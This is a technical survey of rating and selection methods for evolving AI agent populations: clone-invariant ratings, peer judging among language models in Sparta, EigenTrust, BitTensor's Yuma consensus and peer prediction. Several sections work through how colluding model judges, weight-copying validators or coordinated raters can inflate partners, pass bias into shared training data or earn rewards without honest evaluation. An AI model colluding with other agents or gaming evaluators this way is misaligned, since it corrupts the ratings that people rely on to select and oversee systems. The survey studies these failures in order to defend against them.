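Balduzzi and colleagues state a general theorem that adding copies of an agent leaves the ratings unchanged, but this can fail when agents tie at the top. Suppose X and Y are evenly matched and both beat Z, with log-odds of 1 for X and 3 for Y. Any mix of X and Y is unbeatable, and the most even one gives each a weight of 1/2, so Z's rating is −2. With a second copy of Y, the most even mix gives all three a weight of 1/3, and Z's rating falls to −2.33. The proof shows that splitting Y's old weight between the copies still gives an equilibrium, but not that it gives the most even one. Exact ties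 are rare in measured win rates, so this probably matters little in practice.

Sudden jumps in ratings are a more practical concern. Balduzzi and colleagues construct a cycle of three agents and gradually give the first one an advantage. At some point, the equilibrium switches from an equal mix of two agents to the first agent alone. The second agent's rating then drops at once from 0 to −1.5, which is equivalent to its chance of winning falling from 50% to 18%. If selection used these ratings, a small error in one measured win rate could decide whether that agent survived.

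Standard methods can solve a two-player game of this kind in polynomial time. Collecting the data takes more work, because the rating method needs a win rate for every pair of agents, or 4,950 pairs for a population of 100. It also gives the same rating to every agent with weight in the equilibrium, which preserves variety but means the ratings can't be used to select among those agents.

### Deviation ratings

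Nash averaging applies only when there are two sides and one side's gain is the other's loss, which isn't the case in many evaluations. When two language models answer the same prompt, for example, the choice of prompt also matters, and a useful prompt separates the models. This can be treated as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses the prompt. Such games can have many Nash equilibria that imply different ratings, and finding even one can be very hard.

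Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, use a different kind of equilibrium, called a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is a probability distribution σ over combinations of choices, such that no player would do better on average by committing to one fixed choice instead. The rating of a choice *a* is what its player would gain by switching to it:

r(a) = Σₛ σ(s) · [G(a, s′) − G(s)].

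Here *s* is a combination of choices, s′ is the other players' choices in *s*, and G is the player's payoff. In an equilibrium this gain is never positive, so the best possible rating is 0.

Many distributions satisfy the definition. The method looks for the one that makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes the ratings of the choices with that gain, and repeats this for the rest until every choice has a rating.

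Marris and colleagues prove that the resulting ratings always exist, are unique and are clone-invariant. A copy adds a constraint identical to an existing one and does not change which gains are possible. The method also avoids the problem with ties because it never compares how evenly different equilibria spread their weight. Adding an agent that chooses at random among existing agents' strategies also leaves those agents' ratings unchanged. The new agent's rating is the average of theirs, weighted by how often it chooses each strategy.

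Each step is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time, but the programs can be large. With 17 models and 500 prompts, σ has 17 × 17 × 500 = 144,500 entries, and the method takes up to 534 steps. It also needs a payoff for every combination.

The researchers tested deviation ratings as a fitness measure in a simple evolutionary loop. They started with eight random strategies for each player, then repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random strategies and measured how far the population was from an equilibrium of the full game. In a game where one side's gain was the other's loss, both deviation ratings and plain averages brought the population closer to equilibrium. In a game with more mixed interests, only deviation ratings did. Average payoffs fell by about the same amount under both methods. The test shows that deviation ratings can guide selection.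 It does not show that they withstand a build-up of clones, because the replacements were random strategies and not copies of the survivors.

### Equilibrium ratings for open-ended evaluation

Liu, Gemp and colleagues still choose the most even equilibrium but measure evenness differently. Ordinary entropy counts each copy as a separate option. If a player can choose A or any of nine copies of B, the most even choice by this measure gives the copies of B 90% of the weight. Their measure, affinity entropy, compares the payoffs of every pair of options and treats options with identical payoffs as one, so A gets half the weight and the copies of B share the other half.

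In their game, a "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and a third player chooses a prompt. The king earns between −1 and 1 depending on which model's answer a judge prefers. The prompt player earns more when the judge's preference is stronger. The rebel earns the negative of the king's payoff, or −1 if it picks the same model as the king. A model's rating is what the king would gain by switching to it at the selected equilibrium, which can be a Nash or a coarse correlated equilibrium.

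Liu and colleagues tested these ratings on 17 language models and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark built to separate leading models. They chose prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly and added as many as 500 exact copies of them, enough to double the benchmark. Gemini's Elo ranking had dropped considerably after they added 250 copies. Under both versions of the equilibrium ratings, Gemini stayed in first place throughout. When they selected equilibria by ordinary entropy instead, the rankings changed as they added copies.

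They also tried up to 1,000 near-copies, made by adding random noise of up to 0.01 to the payoffs. The proof of invariance doesn't cover near-copies, but the equilibrium rankings changed only gradually. The Elo rankings were again badly distorted.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge in these tests and may have favoured its own answers, so its first place is weak evidence that it was the best model. The comparison between rating methods is more reliable because both used the same judgements.

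Collecting those judgements takes the most work. The researchers asked for eight on each prompt for each pair of models, a total of 544,000. They report that ordinary hardware can handle the calculation for tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models, but that going further would be difficult.

### Voting rules

Another approach treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst. Ranked Pairs, a voting rule that Nicolaus Tideman analysed in 1987, compares the agents two at a time. It accepts the results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted.

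Suppose 100 tasks favour A over B by 70 to 30, B over C by 65 to 35, and C over A by 60 to 40. Ranked Pairs accepts the first two results and skips the third, so the ranking is A, B, C. If every task ranks a copy of C right next to the original, the copy has the same margins as C against A and B, and A still wins.

Ranked Pairs guarantees that clones do not change the top-ranked agent in the classical voting setting, as Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*. The calculation takes little computation for populations of moderate size, since it mainly involves sorting the pairs of agents. But the rule ignores how much better one agent did than another on each task.

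The guarantee also covers only copied candidates, not copied tasks. Each copy of a task counts as another vote, and extra votes are supposed to influence the result. A participant who can submit the same task 500 times gets 500 votes under Ranked Pairs, whereas the equilibrium methods would treat those tasks as one.

### How much data the methods need

A method that resists copies may still be a poor measure of fitness if it takes too many matches to give a reliable ranking. Lanctot and colleagues compared ranking methods as results came in one at a time. Their error measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines failing to identify the top three agents with putting agents in the wrong order. The table gives the average error over 10,000 pairwise comparisons for eight simulated agents on 50 tasks and eight agents on 57 Atari games.

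| Method | Simulated agents | Atari agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average score | 0.003 | 0.242 |
| Elo | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Ranked Pairs | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.241 |

The simulated figures are for tasks that gave mostly the same ranking of agents. Elo did well in both settings, despite its theoretical weaknesses. Ranked Pairs had about twice Elo's error on the simulated agents but slightly less error than Elo on Atari, so it can protect against clones without losing much accuracy.

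Nash averaging did badly in a version where agents play against tasks. The task player picks the tasks on which agents score worst, and those tasks may rank the agents very differently from the rest. The agent-against-agent version in the cycle example has no task player, so these results do not show how well that version would do. The researchers also used different variants of Nash averaging in the two settings, one that recalculated from all the data so far and one that learned as it went.

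### Exact and approximate copies

The proofs cover copies whose results are identical against every opponent, but evolution mostly produces mutated offspring, which differ slightly from their parents. Even exact copies will have different measured win rates over a finite number of matches because of chance.

Affinity entropy can in principle give partial credit for similarity, but someone has to decide how similar two options must be to count as similar. Too strict a standard misses mutated copies, while too loose a standard merges agents with real differences and may give a useful mutation little weight. Liu, Gemp and colleagues used a very strict standard, under which the noisy prompts in the 1,000-copy test would have counted as almost entirely distinct from one another. The rankings in that test therefore probably stayed stable because the method used an equilibrium, not because the new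 entropy measure detected the copies.

The designer of an evolving population knows which agents descend from which, but these methods ignore that information. The designer can use it to give each family a fixed total weight when averaging results, so that leaving more offspring does not give a family more influence over other agents' ratings. This also works with Elo. It fails when an attacker registers copies as unrelated newcomers, and it becomes less accurate as relatives become less alike.

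### Thrown matches and false votes

Clone invariance removes the effect of repeated results but doesn't prevent agents from faking results. Suppose C, in the cycle of three, starts losing to A on purpose, so that A wins 90% of their matches. A now beats both other agents, so Nash averaging puts all the weight on A, and the ratings of B and C fall to −2.2. These ratings are computed correctly from false data, and adding or removing copies would not reveal that C lost on purpose.

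Nash averaging makes some thrown matches useless. An agent that loses to everyone gets no weight in the equilibrium, so losing to its partner doesn't help the partner. To help, a colluder has to be strong enough against other agents to get some weight. False votes have the same effect as thrown matches, because they change the recorded result of a comparison.

### Public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, shows why these defences are hard to apply. Users submit a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site combines the votes into Elo ratings, which developers try to improve with each release.

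Marris and colleagues point out that anyone can submit any prompt any number of times. Someone who knows what a model is good at could raise its rating by submitting many similar prompts that suit it, even if every vote is honest. Because the ratings all depend on one another, a false vote in a match between two models can also change a third model's rating.

Deviation ratings would discount the repeated prompts, but they need results for every model on every prompt. Each Chatbot Arena prompt has answers from only two models. Marris and colleagues therefore tested their method on LiveBench, a benchmark that scores every model on 18 tasks. On data from August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, each with strengths on different tasks. Elo ratings were almost identical to plain averages, and neither method produced this four-way tie.

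A developer could also test many near-copies of a model privately and publish only the one with the highest rating. If the variants are equally good and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest of 10 ratings would be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 20 about 19 points too high. Clone invariance does not prevent this, because only one variant appears in the ranking. The operator could remove the advantage by rating the published variant only on votes cast after the developer chose it.

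## What happens when the agents rate one another?

When agents rate one another's work, each judge is also a competitor. It can improve its own standing by underrating rivals, or help a partner by overrating the partner's work. Many systems also give highly rated agents more say in later ratings, so a group that overrates its members can gain influence over those ratings.

### Peer judging in Sparta

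The experiments in *SPARTA ALIGNMENT* used ten versions of one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on different data. All ten started with the same reputation. For each prompt, Sparta picks one model at random and then an opponent, which 40% of the time must be among the five models closest to it in reputation. Both models respond, and the other eight score the responses on a ten-point scale. If judge k has reputation Rₖ and gives model i a score of sᵢₖ, the model's overall score is

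s̄ᵢ = Σₖ Rₖsᵢₖ / Σₖ Rₖ.

The model with the higher overall score wins. After 1,000 prompts, all ten models train on the results, learning to prefer the winning responses. The researchers ran eight such cycles.

After a match against model j, model i's reputation changes by

κ · (s̄ᵢ − s̄ⱼ) · tanh(σᵢ) · max(|Φ(z) − Φ(−z)|, ε).

Here κ is a constant, σᵢ measures how much the model's reputation has fluctuated recently, and ε is a small minimum. The term z is the difference between the two reputations divided by √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

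Reputation seems to help when the judges are honest. Removing reputation updates lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 7.12 to 6.17 and accuracy on school mathematics problems from 81.3% to 76.5%. But the average correlation between a model's reputation and its performance was only 0.21. The researchers chose the final model by its score on separate validation questions, so the reported gains do not depend on reputation identifying the best model.

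### How a group of judges gains weight

Suppose three of the ten models collude, and one of them faces an outsider. The eight judges include two colluders, and all have equal reputations. The honest judges give the colluder's response 6 points and the outsider's 7. The colluding judges give their partner 10 and the outsider 1. The overall scores are then

The colluder scores (6 × 6 + 2 × 10) / 8 = 7.0, and the outsider scores (6 × 7 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 5.5.

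The worse response wins by 1.5 points. If such wins double the colluders' reputations, the same scores produce a margin of 3.0. More generally, colluding judges who hold a fraction w of the judging weight can overturn an honest lead of d points when

w > d / (9 + d).

The dishonest models need 10% of the weight to overturn a one-point lead and 25% to overturn a three-point lead. All ten models then train on the false result, so the honest models also learn to prefer the worse response.

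Sparta's update rule can speed up this process. The researchers intended its last factor to give larger gains for defeating stronger opponents. But as printed, the factor depends only on the size of the reputation gap, so a favourite gains as much from beating a weak opponent as the weak opponent would gain from an upset. The factor is at its minimum when two models have equal reputations, and it rises to 0.68 when z is 1. With a minimum of 0.01, the value used in a later version of the system, a win at that gap would count 68 times as much as a win between equals. Under Elo, by contrast, a favourite gains little from an expected win.

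Sparta also permanently reduces the judging weight of some models. From the second cycle on, it picks one more low-ranked model each cycle and cuts its weight. The lowest-ranked model's weight falls to 0, the next one's to 0.1, and so on up to 0.6. If Sparta picks seven different models, the other three hold 59% of the weight even when all reputations are equal. A group that pushed honest judges to the bottom early would keep much of its advantage even if those judges' reputations later recovered.

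A designer can limit how much a rater's reputation counts. *DRF* (Lou, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that uses peer ratings to decide which agents get paid work. It weights each rater in proportion to eʳ, where r is the rater's reputation. If reputations stay between 0 and 1, the most trusted agent's ratings count at most 2.7 times as much as the least trusted agent's. This slows the feedback loop but leaves colluders the weight they started with. As printed, the system's penalty for bad work is also flawed, because the loss of reputation is proportional to the agent's score, so an agent that every peer scores at zero loses nothing.

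If selection used reputation as fitness, overrated agents would leave more copies, and each copy would rate the group favorably. The group's weight in the ratings would then grow with its numbers as well as its reputation.

### Tests with adversarial models

The main experiments in the Sparta paper include no colluding judges. The paper warns in its ethics statement that a biased model could gain reputation and pass its bias on to the other models, but the main experiments test neither this case nor a deliberate attack.

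Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, built a successor with the same reputation-weighted judging. They acknowledge that someone who controls a single model could inflate its reputation, skew the judging and insert harmful examples into everyone's training data. They consider reputation weighting a partial protection but not a formal defence. The danger is greatest in small pools. One of theirs had four models, which leaves two judges per match. If one judge favoured its partner and both judges had equal reputations, the partner would win unless the honest judge put the opponent nine points ahead.

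In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can identify an adversary among themselves. They added one malicious model to a group of five and tried two types of defence. In one, the models in a discussion voted on which of them looked suspicious and excluded those models. In the other, an outside supervisor scored each model's initial answer and disabled the lowest scorers. The defences with a supervisor worked better overall and restored 95% to 97% of the original performance.

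One of the supervisors was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which the researchers had made all the participants, so it was probably not a much better judge than the participants were. Its advantage may have come from being independent, or from scoring answers instead of voting on suspects. The malicious model acted alone, and a colluding group would presumably make internal votes even less reliable.

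### Keeping an agent's ratings out of its own selection

The simplest defence is to ensure that an agent's ratings can't affect its own selection. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (2016) points out that in ordinary peer selection, an agent that would not be selected can benefit from lowering its ratings of the agents that would be.

Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) studied the basic form of the problem in *Sum of Us*. Each of n agents names the agents it approves of, and the designer must select k of them, ideally those with the most approvals. Each agent cares only about being selected. A selection rule is strategyproof if no agent can change its own chance of selection by changing its report.

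Alon and colleagues proved that a strategyproof rule without randomness can fail completely. Suppose a rule must select one of two agents who approve of each other, and it selects agent 1. If agent 2 then withdraws its approval, the rule still can't select agent 2, because under a strategyproof rule an agent's own report can't affect whether it is selected. The rule therefore selects agent 1, which has no approvals, over agent 2, which has one.

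The same failure occurs for any number of places k smaller than n. Because k is smaller than n, the rule rejects at least one agent when everyone is silent, and we can label that agent n. The proof needs only the cases in which nobody else can receive approvals. Each of the other n − 1 agents either approves of agent n or stays silent, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases. If the rule never completely fails, it must select agent n in every case except the one where everyone is silent, which is an odd number of cases. Each other agent's selection is independent of its own report, so the cases in which the rule selects that agent come in pairs that differ only in that report, and their number is even. The total number of selections across all cases is therefore odd. But the rule selects k agents in each of 2ⁿ⁻¹ cases, and that total is even, so no such rule exists.

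Alon and colleagues' partition mechanism avoids the problem by dividing the agents into two groups at random. To choose k agents, it selects about k/2 from each group, counting only approvals from the other group. An agent's approvals can therefore affect who is selected from the other group but never from its own. On average, the selected agents have at least a quarter of the approvals that the best possible selection would have.

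When there is only one place, the quarter comes from multiplying two halves. The most approved agent has a one in two chance of being in the group that gets the place, and on average half of its approvals come from the other group. The guarantee improves as the number of places grows, provided the designer also uses more groups.

Fixed quotas can remove better agents even when everyone is honest. If a designer randomly splits 20 agents into equal halves and keeps the five best from each, the ten best agents divide evenly only 34% of the time. Otherwise, at least one of them loses its place to a weaker agent.

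### Why partners can still trade votes

The partition mechanism stops an agent from helping itself but not from helping a partner. If A and B land in different groups, each agent's rating helps determine whether the other gets a place, so both can gain by overrating each other. They don't need to know the partition in advance, since they can agree to always overrate each other and benefit whenever the random partition separates them.

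Partitioning doesn't dilute a larger group's influence. Suppose five of 20 agents collude. Without a partition, 19 agents rate each colluder, and four of them (21%) are its partners. With two equal halves, ten agents rate it, and on average 2.1 of them (again 21%) are its partners.

A selection rule is group-strategyproof if no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. Alon and colleagues show that, in the worst case, such a rule can do little better than choosing agents at random. With 100 agents and ten places, random selection can get only 1/10 of the approvals that the best selection would have, and a group-strategyproof rule can raise that worst case to at most 1/9.9.

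Evolution breaks the assumption that only an agent's own selection matters. A mutation could make agents overrate others that carry it. No agent would gain from its own report, but carriers in one group would help carriers in the other, so the mutation would spread without any agreement among them. A designer who knows the family tree could put close relatives in the same group, where their ratings of one another don't count. This would not stop unrelated agents from trading votes, or an attacker from registering relatives as strangers.

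### Trust that starts with known honest peers

Another approach is to give ratings weight only if they trace back to agents the designer already trusts. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed a method of this kind, EigenTrust, in 2003 for file-sharing networks. It repeatedly updates each peer's trust tⱼ by

tⱼ ← (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + a·pⱼ.

Here cᵢⱼ is the share of peer i's positive ratings that go to peer j. The values pⱼ divide a total of 1 among the peers that the designer trusts from the start, and a determines how much weight those peers receive directly. A peer becomes trusted when trusted peers rate it well.

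Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 why some such starting point is necessary. They proved that no symmetric reputation rule can resist false identities. A rule is symmetric if reputations depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on which agents occupy which positions. An attacker can defeat such a rule by creating a false copy of every agent and reproducing all the original ratings among the copies. The copy of the top-rated agent then occupies the same position as the original, so the rule must give both the same reputation.

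EigenTrust is not symmetric, because it treats the trusted peers differently. If no honest peer rates the false network, its trust falls to zero, whatever its size. But the attacker can still multiply trust that it has earned. Suppose honest peers, including the trusted ones, give colluders a fraction q of their ratings, while colluders give all of theirs to one another. The colluders' share of all trust settles at

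(1 − a)q / (a + (1 − a)q).

With a = 0.15 and q = 1%, an attacker with two identities would get 5.4% of the trust, compared with about 0.8% for an attacker with a single identity, which can't rate itself. Further identities add nothing. A larger a reduces the gain from the second identity but makes the results depend more on the opinions of a few chosen peers.

Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which an asymmetric rule resists false identities. One example scores each agent by the strongest single chain of ratings that leads to it from a trusted agent. If honest agents rate only the attacker's main identity, every chain to a false identity passes through that main identity first, so praise from the false identities can't help the attacker.

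Each agent can also be its own starting point for judging the others. In *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), every agent uses a local monitor to privately estimate how reliable its peers are. These estimates help an agent decide whom to listen to, but selection needs one score per agent, so a designer would still have to decide whose estimates count.

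### BitTensor's product of rank and trust

Rao, Steeves and colleagues (2021) describe *BitTensor*, a network in which machine-learning models rate one another and earn tokens. They tried to do without chosen peers by relying on the majority of stake, where a peer's stake is the number of tokens it holds. Each peer's ratings count in proportion to its stake, so a participant gains no extra weight by splitting its stake among many accounts.

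The rank of peer j is the sum of its ratings, weighted by stake:

rⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼsᵢ,

where wᵢⱼ is the rating that peer i gives peer j and sᵢ is peer i's stake. Paying new tokens in proportion to rank would let colluders enrich themselves by rating only one another. The ledger can't detect this, because it has no access to the models and can't check whether a rating is honest.

The researchers therefore added a second quantity, trust, which depends on how much of the network's stake connects to a peer through chains of ratings. An S-shaped function turns that share into a number between 0 and 1. In their simulation, a group with share x has trust

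t = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))).

Trust is 0.73 for a group with 60% of the stake and 0.27 for a group with 40%. A peer's incentive is its rank multiplied by its trust, and the network pays out new tokens in proportion to incentive. A group with less than half of the stake therefore receives a smaller share of the new tokens than it holds of the existing stake, so its share of the stake shrinks.

The simulation starts with honest peers holding 51% of the stake and colluders holding 49%. Each step adds 10% to the total stake. The code treats the two groups identically, so swapping their labels gives the result for colluders who start with 51%.

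| Steps | Colluders' share, starting at 49% | Colluders' share, starting at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| 1 | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| 6 | 46.6% | 53.4% |
| 11 | 41.1% | 58.9% |
| 91 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

The rule thus gradually removes colluders if they hold less than half of the stake, but it removes the honest peers if colluders hold more than half.

### What the BitTensor simulation assumes

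The simulation contains two blocks of stake and no individual peers or ratings. It confirms how the formula behaves when all honest peers connect to one another and colluders connect only among themselves, but real networks may satisfy neither condition.

Suppose the honest peers hold 60% of the stake but form three separate groups of 20% each, perhaps because they work on different tasks. A colluding group with the other 40% has a trust of 0.27, while each honest group has 0.05, so the colluders receive 79% of the new tokens.

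Rao and colleagues recognised this risk and added a procedure that scales down the stake of poorly connected peers until most rewards go to peers that the majority trusts. They say the procedure converges on the largest connected part of the network, which in this example would be the colluding group.

Colluders may also do enough useful work to earn some honest ratings. Once they pass the trust threshold, low trust no longer limits them, and their ratings of one another raise their rank. Suppose such a group holds 30% of the stake and gives all its ratings to its own members, while honest peers give it 10% of theirs. Its share of the total rank is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 37%.

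Colluders keep their old tokens, so their share falls only as fast as new tokens dilute it. If each step added 1% instead of 10%, the fall from 49% to 41% would take roughly ten times as many steps. Bittensor's token, TAO, has a fixed maximum supply, which also limits the dilution. A group that held 49% when half of all tokens existed would still own at least 24.5% once the rest had been issued, unless it sold some.

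Finally, stake measures wealth and not honesty. An attacker doesn't have to earn a majority through good ratings if it can buy one.

### Yuma consensus

Bittensor later replaced this formula with a method called Yuma consensus, described in *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025). The network now consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work. Miners do the work and validators score it. Miners receive 41% of new tokens, validators 41% and the subnet's creator 18%.

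For each miner, Yuma consensus finds the stake-weighted median of the validators' scores and clips scores that lie too far from it. Suppose validators with 60% of the stake give a miner a weight of 0.10, and colluding validators with the other 40% give it 0.50. A plain weighted average is

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.26.

The weighted median is 0.10. Cutting the colluders' scores to the median also brings the average to 0.10, so their exaggeration gains the miner nothing. If the colluders held 51% of the stake, however, the median would be 0.50, their scores would not be cut, and the average would rise to about 0.30.

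Lowering high scores does not protect a miner from low ones. If the colluders gave a competitor zero instead of 0.10, the competitor's average would fall to 0.06 unless the rule also raised scores below the median.

### How concentrated Bittensor's stake is

A defence that tolerates any minority of stake works only if a majority is hard to assemble. Lui and Sun measured how stake was distributed among 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets controlled 51% of the stake, which amounts to only a few accounts in a subnet with a few hundred wallets.

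These percentages depend partly on which wallets the researchers counted. The count included miners, most of whom may have little reason to hold a large stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% still held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. One person may own several wallets, which would make a majority even easier to assemble, while a validator's wallet may include stake from many supporters who could withdraw it. The study shows that small coalitions could take control, but it doesn't show that any did.

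Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which also develops decentralised AI. Their data end one day before a major change to Bittensor's rules, so the figures describe the earlier system. Lui and Sun also found that larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

Stake predicted rewards much better than performance did. For miners, the correlation between stake and reward was 0.50 to 0.80 in most subnets, compared with 0.10 to 0.30 between performance and reward. But "performance" means the trust score that validators assign, so the study has no independent measure of work quality. Lui and Sun suggest basing rewards more on this score, which would also increase the incentive to manipulate it.

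One proposal for making a majority harder to assemble is to cap stake at the 88th percentile, which reportedly raises the number of wallets needed. But a cap would also give large holders a reason to split their tokens among several wallets. Voting weight would then depend partly on how many identities a holder has, and the network would lose the protection against false identities that stake weighting provides.

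### Copying other validators' ratings

Yuma consensus pays validators more when their scores agree with the stake-weighted median. A validator can therefore earn rewards by copying scores that others have published, without evaluating anyone. Lui and Sun mention this practice, known as weight copying, but do not measure how common it is.

Copying makes the ratings less informative. If validators with more than half of the stake repeat the previous median, the ratings stop changing. A miner could then stop doing good work and keep its score, while a validator that noticed would lose rewards for disagreeing. If the copiers all follow one large validator, they multiply its influence. For example, a validator with 15% of the stake would control the median once validators holding another 36% copied it.

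One countermeasure is to keep ratings secret until everyone has submitted one. *TRUST* (2026), which proposes a decentralised system for auditing AI, uses a two-step procedure called commit-reveal. Each auditor first combines its vote with a random number and submits a cryptographic hash of the two, a fingerprint that does not disclose the vote. After the deadline, the auditors reveal their votes and random numbers, and the system checks them against the hashes. An auditor that fails to reveal its vote loses its stake for that round, which discourages auditors from backing out after seeing how others voted.

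The procedure prevents auditors from copying votes in the current round, but they can still reuse scores from an earlier one. In a network like Bittensor, where the same miners return round after round, old scores would often be close enough to earn most of the reward. Colluders can also agree on their votes privately before they commit.

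## Can honest rating be made to pay when no one can check the answer?

Bittensor pays validators for agreeing with the median score, so a validator that copies others' scores can earn as much as one that does its own rating. Any scheme that pays raters without knowing the right answer has this problem, because it can use only the raters' own reports. When the truth cannot be checked, peer prediction pays agents according to how their reports relate to other agents' reports. If these payments count as fitness, honest rating spreads only when honest raters earn more than other raters.

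### Paying raters to agree

The simplest scheme, output agreement, gives a rater a reward of 1 if its answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer who judged the same item, and 0 otherwise. It goes back to a 2004 computer game by Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish in which players labelled images.

Suppose raters judge whether pieces of work are good or bad, and each is paid when its rating matches a peer's. Half the pieces are good, and each rater is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of other raters' errors. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A rater that always answers "good" would match an honest peer only half the time. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, since no rater gains by switching strategy while the others stay honest.

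But if every rater always answers "good", every pair matches and each rater earns 1. This is also an equilibrium, and raters earn more than they would in the honest equilibrium without having to look at the work. Economists call it an uninformative equilibrium because the reports do not depend on what the raters saw. Once raters who always answer "good" exceed about 26% of the population, they earn more than honest raters, so selection favors them.

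When most answers are the same, honesty may not be an equilibrium. If 90% of the work is good, an honest rater that judges a piece bad should expect an honest peer to agree only 38% of the time, so it would earn more by answering "good". Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016) point out in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* that output agreement supports honesty only if a rater's own impression is the most likely impression for its peer.

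In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed treating each answer as a forecast of the peer's answer. In the balanced example, answering "good" would count as forecasting a 68% chance that the peer will answer "good". The payment then comes from a proper scoring rule, which on average pays a forecaster most for stating its true beliefs. This makes honesty an equilibrium even when most work is good, but the designer must know the probabilities in advance.

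Uninformative equilibria can still pay more than honesty. Under the Brier score, a standard scoring rule, honest raters in the example would earn 0.56 each, while raters who always answer "good" would earn 0.80. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) showed that when there are two possible answers, a well-chosen scoring rule and a small change to the payments can generally make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. This method also relies on knowing the probabilities.

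### Correlated agreement

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a scheme in 2013 that works for two possible answers without this knowledge. It is the two-answer case of what researchers now call correlated agreement. Each rater judges several items. For an item *k* that raters *i* and *j* both judged, rater *i* earns

1[rᵢ(k) = rⱼ(k)] − 1[rᵢ(l) = rⱼ(m)],

where *l* and *m* are two other items, different from each other, and 1[…] equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. The subtracted term measures how often the two raters would agree out of habit, without having looked at the same thing.

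| Pair of raters | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always answer "good" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One honest, one always answers "good" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they think | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One honest, one reports the opposite | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

Raters who always give the same answer now earn nothing, so any honest raters have an advantage over them. The scheme cannot distinguish a population of honest raters from one in which everyone reports the opposite. This matters less in practice, because raters who reverse their answers lose to honest ones unless they are already a majority, and a few trusted judgements would reveal the reversal.

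### Colluding on an irrelevant feature

The subtraction removes the benefit of always giving the same answer, but colluders can still coordinate on answers that vary from item to item. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) note that students grading an essay can see its length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance and base their grades on these features.

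Suppose half the essays are long, length is unrelated to quality, and colluders answer "good" for every long essay. Two colluders always agree on the same essay and agree half the time across different essays, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, nearly three times what two honest raters earn. A colluder and an honest rater earn 0 from each other.

If colluders have share γ of the population and the designer pairs raters at random, colluders earn 0.5γ on average and honest raters earn 0.18(1 − γ). Colluders do better when

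γ > 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5) ≈ 26%.

This threshold comes from a worked example, not a published bound. It equals the threshold for constant answers under output agreement because, when all answers are balanced, correlated agreement subtracts one half from everyone's pay. The colluders therefore regain their old advantage by switching from a constant answer to a balanced one.

Selection is slow near the threshold. If each rater's fitness is 1 plus its pay, colluders that start at 30% of the population take until generation 15 to exceed half of it under the replicator rule, while those that start at 25% become rarer.

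The threshold depends heavily on how accurately honest raters judge. If they are right with probability *a* and a share *p* of the work is good, two honest raters earn 2p(1 − p)(2a − 1)² on average.

| Honest raters' accuracy | Share of work that is good | Honest pair's score | Colluders do better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 0.41 | 45% |
| 90% | 50% | 0.32 | 39% |
| 80% | 50% | 0.18 | 26% |
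| 70% | 50% | 0.08 | 14% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.02 | 4% |
| 80% | 90% | 0.06 | 11% |

The scheme is therefore weakest on items that are hard to judge, for which the designer often has no answer key.

Careful judgement also takes effort. If that effort reduces an honest rater's payoff by 0.05 per item in the balanced example, the threshold falls from 26% to 19%. If it reduces the payoff by more than 0.18, honest raters lose even to raters who always give the same answer. This may be a problem in practice. *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment* (Shnayder and Parkes, 2016) simulated several schemes on three million peer assessments from the online course provider edX. Raters gained relatively little from extra effort under any of the schemes, because peers often disagreed.

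### Why a better formula would not solve the problem

Gao and colleagues proved that this weakness extends beyond correlated agreement. If a scheme pays raters based only on their reports, works for three or more raters and needs no advance knowledge of how their impressions are distributed, it cannot guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium when raters can observe more than one thing about an item.

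The proof relies on the scheme's payments depending only on the raters' reports. Suppose there is one equilibrium in which all raters report on quality and another in which they all report on length. If reporting on length pays at least as much, honesty is not the best-paid equilibrium. If reporting on quality pays more, there is another possible set of essays in which the two statistical patterns are swapped, so that length varies the way quality used to. Reports about length then look just like the earlier reports about quality, so the scheme now pays more for them.

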